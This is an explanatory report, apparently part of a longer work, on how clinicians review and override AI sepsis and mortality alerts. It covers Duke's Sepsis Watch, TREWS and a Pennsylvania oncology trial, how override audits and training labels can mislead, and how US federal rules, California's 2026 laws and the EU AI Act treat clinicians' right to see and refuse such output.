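Duke's emergency department began using Sepsis Watch in November 2018. A neural network updates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. A rapid response nurse, who may be elsewhere in the hospital, checks the chart of any patient who is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis, then phones the emergency doctor. The doctor can start treatment, ask the nurse to keep watching or rule sepsis out. No patient goes on the treatment list until the doctor has reviewed the case and agreed, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). The team also agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour for the nurse.

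A doctor can decline in one sentence, and the nurse will usually accept it. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that she did not argue with doctors because "they're the ones that know the patient". Some doctors still feared a lawsuit if they declined and the patient later developed sepsis. Others found the calls disruptive, and the team later stopped requiring nurses to phone a doctor who had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

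The nurses filter the alerts but cannot explain them. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that staff made up their own explanations, and that one nurse wrongly believed the software searched the record for keywords. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed only 15 people, four of whom had helped to develop the system, so their generally favourable account may be too positive.

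TREWS, the sepsis system used at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, sends each alert to the treating clinician, who can see which factors triggered it and confirm or dismiss it. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that the system raised alerts on nearly 32,000 cases over two years. Clinicians evaluated almost 90 percent of them and confirmed 38 percent as sepsis. Because TREWS records a response, the hospitals can distinguish alerts that clinicians rejected from alerts that nobody opened. Many published override rates do not make that distinction.

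In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This difference, like the antibiotic times described earlier, may partly reflect which patients plainly looked septic.

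Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) describe a University of Pennsylvania trial in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians on Serious Illness Conversations Among Patients With Cancer*. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, oncology clinicians received an email that compared how often they and their colleagues had discussed patients' goals and wishes, and listed up to six high-risk patients due for appointments. The software preselected these patients for a text message reminding the clinician to have the conversation on the day of the appointment. Clinicians could deselect anyone for whom they thought a reminder was inappropriate.

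Nine clinics switched to this system in random order. Among high-risk patients, clinicians recorded a conversation at 15.2 percent of visits with the system and 3.6 percent without it. The default had a large effect, but clinicians could still skip the conversation, and they recorded none at about 85 percent of high-risk visits. But the missing conversations are hard to interpret, because an oncologist may have disagreed with the prediction, run out of time, or had the same conversation a month earlier.

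| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS | Pennsylvania trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output first | A rapid response nurse | The treating clinician | The oncology clinician |
| How to decline | Tell the nurse by phone | Dismiss the alert | Deselect the patient, or ignore the reminder |
| If nobody responds | The patient stays on the nurse's screen | The alert stays unevaluated | The reminder arrives anyway |

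Requiring a named person to respond to an alert seems worth the interruption in an emergency such as sepsis. If the alert is about a conversation that can wait a week, a reminder that clinicians can switch off or ignore does less harm when it is wrong than one they must answer.

### An audit of 200 overrides

Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool raises 500 alerts in three months. Clinicians accept 300 and override 200, an override rate of 40 percent. Two reviewers who did not treat the patients read the records of all 200 overrides. They first see only what the clinician could have known at the time and judge whether the override was reasonable. They then learn what happened to the patient.

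| What the reviewers find | Overrides |
|---|---|
| The patient did not have sepsis | 130 |
| The patient had sepsis | 24 |
| No real disagreement, because the team was already treating or the alert was a repeat | 30 |
| The record is too thin to tell | 16 |
| Total | 200 |

Of the 154 overrides the reviewers could assess, the clinicians were right in 130, or 84 percent. The other 24 were cases with sepsis. The reviewers judged 9 of those overrides reasonable because the signs of infection appeared later, which leaves 15 that look like mistakes in judgement.

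Reviewers need to read a random sample of the accepted alerts, as well as the overrides, before a manager can conclude that the model is poor and the staff are good at spotting its errors. The next table shows two hospitals with the same override rate and the same results for their 200 overrides, but different results for 100 accepted alerts.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts among 100 accepted alerts | 10 | 60 |
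| Estimated false alerts among all 300 accepted | 30 | 180 |
| Share of false alerts that clinicians overrode | 130 of 160 (81%) | 130 of 310 (42%) |
| Share of true alerts that clinicians overrode | 24 of 294 (8%) | 24 of 144 (17%) |
| Share of alerts that were right | 294 of 454 (65%) | 144 of 454 (32%) |

Hospital A has a fairly accurate model and clinicians who usually know when to reject it. At Hospital B, the model is right half as often, and the clinicians accept most of its false alerts. Nobody could have told the hospitals apart from the override rate, or even from a careful review of every override. (A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Hospital A's 30 accepted false alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50.)

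Even this larger audit leaves out patients who never set off an alert. One Duke doctor told Sandhu and colleagues about at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. So reviewers also need a list of patients who developed sepsis without an alert.

Experts often disagree about sepsis, so reviewers should judge each case independently before they compare notes, and the hospital should report how often their judgments differed. If the reviewers cannot agree, it would be unfair to count the case against the clinician.

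Duke set up a committee of nurses, doctors and administrators to oversee Sepsis Watch, with a weekly report. The measures that Sendak and colleagues list cover the number of patients flagged, how long they waited for review, how many went on to treatment and how promptly staff completed each step. None of them tracks what happened to patients whose doctors declined the alert, so the report could not show whether doctors were declining the right alerts.

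Several doctors asked Sandhu and colleagues for feedback on patients whose sepsis the doctors had missed and the software had caught. A hospital could send the result of each audited case to the clinician who made the decision, including cases where the clinician was right to decline the alert. Clinicians who hear only about their mistakes will learn to accept more alerts, whether or not the alerts are correct.

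### When treatment hides the answer

Audits become less reliable when clinicians act on the alerts, because successful treatment can make a true alert look false. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment, and doctors prevent it in 15 of them by giving antibiotics early. The records then show 25 cases of sepsis, so the tool's positive predictive value appears to be 25 percent instead of 40.

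Treatment can also make a false alert look true. Some definitions of sepsis count blood cultures and antibiotics as evidence of infection, so a doctor who orders both because of an alert supplies part of the evidence that the alert was right. That evidence is missing if the doctor declines to order them, so an audit that uses such a definition will tend to make either decision look correct.

The TREWS figures may show the first effect. If clinicians confirmed 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated, they confirmed roughly 11,000. Researchers later identified 9,805 cases of sepsis, of which the system had flagged 82 percent, or about 8,000. If these figures cover the same patients, at least a quarter of the confirmed alerts were for patients the researchers did not count as having sepsis. Some clinicians were probably wrong, but early antibiotics may also have stopped some infections before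 they met the definition of sepsis.

A hospital can avoid the problem for a while by running the tool silently, so that treating doctors do not see the alerts and the alerts cannot change outcomes. Duke did this for three months before Sepsis Watch went live. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay and were told to contact the treating team if a patient needed immediate help. But a silent test describes the patients and practice of that period, and both change. Switching a tool on in different clinics in random order, as Pennsylvania did, gives a fair comparison of patient outcomes with and without it, though it does not show which individual alerts were right.

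### Why overrides make poor training data

Developers need correctly labelled examples to update a model, and a log of accepted and overridden alerts is an unreliable source of them. In the audit above, labelling every override "no sepsis" would mislabel 24 patients who had it, and probably some of the 30 whose clinicians dismissed the alert only because treatment had already started. Accepted alerts could be even less reliable. At Hospital B, labelling them all "sepsis" would be wrong for about 180 of 300.

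A model trained on these labels would learn to predict what clinicians do. If they have been accepting false alerts out of habit, the next version will count similar patients as confirmed cases and may give them higher scores, which clinicians will be even more likely to accept. Sendak and colleagues warn of a related feedback loop, in which Sepsis Watch prompts treatment for patients who never develop sepsis, and say that any retraining will have to account for it.

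A doctor's own orders may also set off the alert, as with Epic's first model. An emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that an hour after ordering blood cultures on any patient, "I'll get a phone call from Sepsis Watch". When this happens, the log records a correct alert if the doctor agrees to treat and an error if the doctor declines, even though a precautionary order triggered the alert.

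Overrides are more useful for choosing which records to review than as training labels. If nurses on a leukaemia ward keep selecting "the prediction seems wrong", reviewers can examine those patients, along with leukaemia patients whose alerts staff accepted and others who had no alert. Developers can then retrain the model on the diagnoses the reviewers agree on, not on the clinicians' clicks. They should test the new version on a random sample of patients, because the reviewed cases will include a much higher proportion of disputed ones than the ward normally sees.

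## What does the law require clinicians to be able to see and refuse?

Hospitals can mostly decide whether a nurse may pause an order and whether anyone reviews her overrides. In the United States, federal rules deal mainly with what software makers disclose, while California has legislated on clinicians' judgement. The European Union's AI Act covers both, but its main duties do not yet apply to medical devices. None of these laws specifically forbids a hospital from punishing a clinician for a reasonable override.

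### The federal test for exempt software

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

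1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing or a run of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about it.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

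The guidance applies these criteria to dozens of examples, several from cancer care:

| Software | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs from a database of trials and shows its inputs, the trials and the basis of the ranking | Exempt | Meets all four criteria |
| Lists lung cancer drugs from the result of an authorised test for mutations in the EGFR gene | Exempt if the clinician can review its basis | Uses a finished test result |
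| Recommends drugs from a file of the patient's gene variants | Device | Analyses a pattern (criterion 1) |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without making clear which facts it used | Device | Gives too little of its basis (criterion 4) |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Gives a specific, urgent output (criteria 3 and 4) |

A vendor whose software fails the test because its method is secret can still sell it as a device under the FDA's device rules. For many products, those rules require the vendor to show before sale that the software is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

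FDA clearance does not guarantee clinicians an explanation of the software's output. The agency authorised ArteraAI's prostate software, for example, but a urologist cannot see which features of a slide raised a patient's estimated risk. The fourth criterion is therefore the closest federal device law comes to a rule against opacity, but a vendor can avoid it by accepting FDA regulation.

### What exempt software should disclose

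The guidance is not binding, and a vendor may find another way to let clinicians review a recommendation. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how staff should obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and any groups of patients in whom it performs unreliably or has not been tested;
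- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The last item would help with the problem, described earlier, of hospitals entering room air whenever the oxygen delivery field was blank. A nurse who saw "oxygen delivery not recorded" would know to check that input before trusting a low score.

The FDA expects vendors to describe the basis of a recommendation even if the software is complex or proprietary. But it accepts a summary of the general approach, such as statistical modelling or machine learning, and does not ask for the formula or the weights. So a model that nobody could work through by hand might still qualify, as long as clinicians could see what it used and how that applied to the patient.

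The mammogram software in the table shows how much detail the agency wants. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and stated its purpose, users and patients. It still failed because they did not adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its training and test data, or the main variables behind each recommendation.

The chemotherapy software passes this test because it identifies the trials it used, explains how the developers selected them, and shows which ones best match the patient. Watson for Oncology would presumably have failed, because the published studies it displayed were not the basis of its rankings.

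The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. The experiments on explanations give this assumption only limited support. A vendor can meet the criterion without showing that clinicians reject more of the software's mistakes, although under the guidance some developers may need to test how people use the product.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

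A sepsis alarm is still legally a medical device no matter how much its vendor discloses. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly, because they cannot properly consider other information. The evidence on automation bias under time pressure is mixed, but a nurse who has a minute to respond does not have time to read a validation study.

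The time a prediction covers can decide whether software is exempt from device regulation. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few ordinary facts can be exempt, but the same software becomes a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A model like the one in the Pennsylvania trial, which estimated cancer patients' risk of dying within 180 days, would probably be exempt if clinicians could review the basis for its estimates.

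The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers options, not software that gives one specific answer or instruction. But under its 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. The guidance's examples include software that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

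Allowing exempt software to show a single option when only one is appropriate means it doesn't have to list bad alternatives. However, the vendor first decides whether only one option is appropriate, because the FDA doesn't review exempt software before sale. A clinician who sees one antibiotic can't tell whether the software evaluated a second and excluded it for a good reason. The vendor should have to disclose enough for her to find out, but she would have to look for that information.

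The 29 January reissue left this policy unchanged. According to the guidance's history, it corrected two pages by deleting a reference to time-critical decisions that did not match the 6 January version.

### The federal rule on source attributes

Another federal rule, HTI-1, applies to some predictive tools whether or not they are medical devices. The Department of Health and Human Services published it in January 2024. It covers developers who seek federal certification for their electronic health record systems, as most large suppliers do.

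Since January 2025, a certified system that comes with a predictive tool has had to include 31 plain-language facts about the tool, called source attributes. They cover the tool's purpose and unsuitable uses, its inputs and training data, the steps its developers took to make it fair, its performance in outside tests and the schedule for updating it. Epic sells certified systems, so the rule should cover the sepsis model it supplies with them.

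A bedside nurse may still see none of the source attributes, because the system only has to make them available to "a limited set of identified users", and a hospital can choose administrators. The developer may state that information is not available for some attributes, including outside validation. The attributes also describe the model in general, so even a nurse with access would not learn why an alert appeared for her patient.

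The rule requires systems to collect users' feedback and the actions they took, but only for simpler alerts based on published evidence or guidelines. It does not require this for predictive tools, where a record of overrides would help at least as much.

In December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source-attribute requirements as part of a broad cut to certification. The department accepted public comments until 27 February 2026. The existing requirements stay in force unless a final rule removes them. Removing them would matter most for urgent tools such as sepsis alarms, because the FDA's list of disclosures is meant for software that seeks the exemption, and those tools cannot qualify for it.

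### California's AB 1979 and SB 503

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve licensed professionals' ability to exercise independent judgement when an AI tool informs care. They also may not use AI to independently perform clinical work that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it.

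Another law firm, Holland & Knight, describes the first duty more strongly in *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), saying that providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional actually exercises independent judgement. A hospital might preserve a nurse's ability to judge just by dropping a rule that she must follow every alert. To ensure that she used her judgement, it would probably also have to give her time and information.

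On either reading, nobody yet knows which steps count as reasonable. Melissa Beebe described a rule that required a doctor's approval. A hospital could defend such a rule by arguing that a nurse often needs a doctor to change treatment even without software. A nurse could answer that judging whether a patient needs an immediate blood draw is part of her job. A licensing board or a court may eventually have to decide.

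World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which relays reporting by the Mercury News, says that physicians' groups opposed early versions of the bill that would have broadly banned AI tools in health care. They dropped their opposition after the bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, narrowed its wording. The final law lets clinicians use AI for advice and lets trainees use AI tools under supervision. It exempts automated messages and paperwork that involve no professional judgement.

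Accounts differ on whether hospitals opposed the law. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), published just after the legislature passed a bill with these provisions, reports that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it because they thought its definition of AI was too broad. World Journal describes the hospital association as neutral. The law may change little at first, since spokespeople for Bonta and the California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, gave no example of a current practice it would stop.

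The boards that license health professionals mostly enforce the law. A physician who breaks it answers to a medical board, and a board can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Enforcement by boards suits cases where software prescribes drugs on its own, but it is less useful to a nurse whose manager has given her a warning for ignoring an alert.

SB 503, which takes effect on the same day, deals mainly with bias but also requires documentation. According to Holland & Knight, developers must tell the organisations that use their tools about intended uses and foreseeable risks. They must also supply documents on the training data, how well it represents different patient groups, the tool's performance, tests for bias, and how to use and monitor the tool. The organisations must monitor the tool's effects and reduce any bias they find. ATA Action, a telehealth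 lobby group, asked Newsom to veto the bill.

The law would help a cancer centre find out whether a sepsis tool's developers had included patients with leukaemia, or at least give it grounds to ask. But the documents go to the organisation, so a hospital nurse would depend on her employer to pass them on, as with the formula for Epic's first sepsis model. A doctor who runs her own practice would receive them directly.

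### AB 2575 and the question of retaliation

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed the other two bills. Assemblymember Liz Ortega wrote it to protect clinicians who had disagreed with a tool, and the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), covered employment and lawsuits.

The employment part would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on" a tool's output. The worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief and issued a citation. She would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within her scope of practice and follow the hospital's written procedures, except any that required her to accept the tool's output or forbade her to override it.

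That exception was the strongest part of the bill for someone in Beebe's position. A hospital that required a blood draw after every sepsis flag could not have used that rule to justify discipline. It probably could have done so if the rule had required a blood draw for every patient with a fever and a fast heart rate, whatever the software showed. Hospitals might therefore have rewritten their protocols to remove any mention of the software.

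The part of AB 2575 on lawsuits covered patients harmed after a clinician followed a tool's bad advice. California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to a California Assembly analysis. AB 2575 would have ruled out the related defence that the clinician's failure to override the tool was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that legally ends the liability of whoever made the earlier mistake.

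Suppose a tool recommends a dangerous dose of chemotherapy, an oncologist prescribes it, and the injured patient sues the vendor. AB 2575 would have barred the vendor from arguing that it owed nothing because the oncologist should have noticed the error. The vendor could still have argued that the oncologist was partly at fault, that the dose did not cause the injury, or that it had clearly warned hospitals about the tool's limits. The ban would also have applied to hospitals that selected or deployed a tool, but not to malpractice suits against licensed clinicians.

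According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2026), the April version of the bill would also have required hospitals and clinics to disclose information about a tool to everyone who used it, including a notice that workers could override it when their judgement or the standard of care called for doing so. The legislature removed this duty before the bill passed on 31 August.

The California Nurses Association (2026) called Assembly Bill 2575 a set of "commonsense safeguards" that would protect clinicians from retaliation for using their judgement and hold developers and hospitals responsible for harm. The California Hospital Association replied in *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) that hospitals shared the bill's goals, but that clinicians already had full authority over care and the bill would set back life-saving technology.

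If clinicians do have that authority, a ban on punishing them for using it should be little burden to hospitals. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* raises a more serious concern, saying the bill would have prevented a hospital from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the final text, since a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for failing to meet the standard of care. But it can be hard to separate discipline for an override from discipline for poor care, because the override may itself be the alleged failure of care, as when a nurse dismisses a true sepsis alert and the patient dies.

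In his veto message, Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner lacked the expertise to judge clinical standards and, according to Holland & Knight, that the "solely based on" test was impractical. The bill tried to avoid the first problem by stating that the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But an official probably could not tell whether a hospital's concern about a nurse's care was genuine or an excuse without forming some view of that care. A future bill could address this by having a panel of clinicians advise the commissioner.

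According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the veto message gave no reason for rejecting the part on lawsuits. Because that part was vetoed, vendors and hospitals can still try to use the defence, though a court need not accept it.

Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pushed for, and that the two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. From July 2027, one of the new laws, SB 947, will stop employers from disciplining staff on the basis of software output alone. It could help a nurse if the only evidence against her was a program's count of the alerts she had dismissed, but not if her manager had also read the patient's chart and decided that she was wrong.

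### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software falls into this class if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is true of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Four of the Act's articles bear on overriding:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer | Enough transparency for the hospital to interpret the output, with instructions on accuracy, limits and known risks |
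| 14 | The developer | A design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output |
| 26 | The hospital | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 86 | The hospital | For certain systems, an explanation to the affected person of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

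Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act come closer than any of the American laws to a right to override. The software has to make refusal possible, and the people who oversee it need the authority to refuse. A nurse benefits only if the hospital assigns oversight to her. If it assigns oversight to a physician or a safety committee, she may still have to phone someone before she can decline an alert.

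The information under Article 13 also goes to the hospital. The instructions must describe any way the system can explain its output, but the article does not expressly require a reason for each score. A hospital would probably learn from them how accurate a sepsis model was, and in which patients, without a nurse learning whether leukaemia had set off a particular alert.

Patients with cancer will get less from Article 86 than its wording suggests. Its right to an explanation applies to uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, but most medical software is high-risk because it is a regulated device. The list does include emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public health care, so a patient whom software placed low in an emergency queue could ask for an explanation if the decision significantly affected her and she thought it had harmed her health. A woman whose oncologist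 followed a tool's treatment ranking usually could not ask for one under this article.

None of the duties on developers and hospitals applies to medical devices yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

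The duties that apply to medical devices could also change before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate revision of the device rules, to move medical devices to a part of the Act under which Articles 13, 14 and 26 would not apply to them directly. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal. If they do, any equivalent duties on hospitals will have to come from device law.

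### Information, refusal and protection compared

| | Right to information | Authority to refuse | Protection after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Facts about some tools, which may reach only users the hospital selects | No general right | None specific to overrides |
| California from January 2027 | Developers' documents go to the hospital or practice | Reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement | None specific to overrides, after the veto of AB 2575 |
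| EU, for medical devices from August 2028 | Instructions go to the hospital | Authority for the people assigned to oversee the tool | Protection for reporting breaches of the Act, but none specific to overrides |

The three regimes have gone furthest on information, but in each of them it may get no further than the hospital's administration. That is reasonable for a validation study, which somebody has to read before the hospital buys the tool, but a short warning that the model performs badly in patients with leukaemia only helps if the nurse on the leukaemia ward sees it.

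The laws differ more on refusal than on what clinicians must be able to see. Under American device law, it matters whether a professional can review a recommendation, but not whether her employer will let her reject it. California and the EU both place a duty on the employer. California's duty covers every licensed professional acting within her scope of practice, including nurses, but "reasonable steps" is left undefined. The EU's duty is more specific about what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, but the hospital chooses that person.

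Protection is the weakest of the three everywhere. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. A nurse who reported that her hospital had given nobody the authority to override a tool could therefore be protected. If she declined an alert without reporting a breach, she would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

From January 2027, a California nurse in Beebe's position will be able to tell her manager that the hospital must by law preserve her independent judgement and should have documents on how the tool's developers tested it. If the hospital disciplines her anyway, she will have to turn to her union contract or to older laws not written for algorithms.
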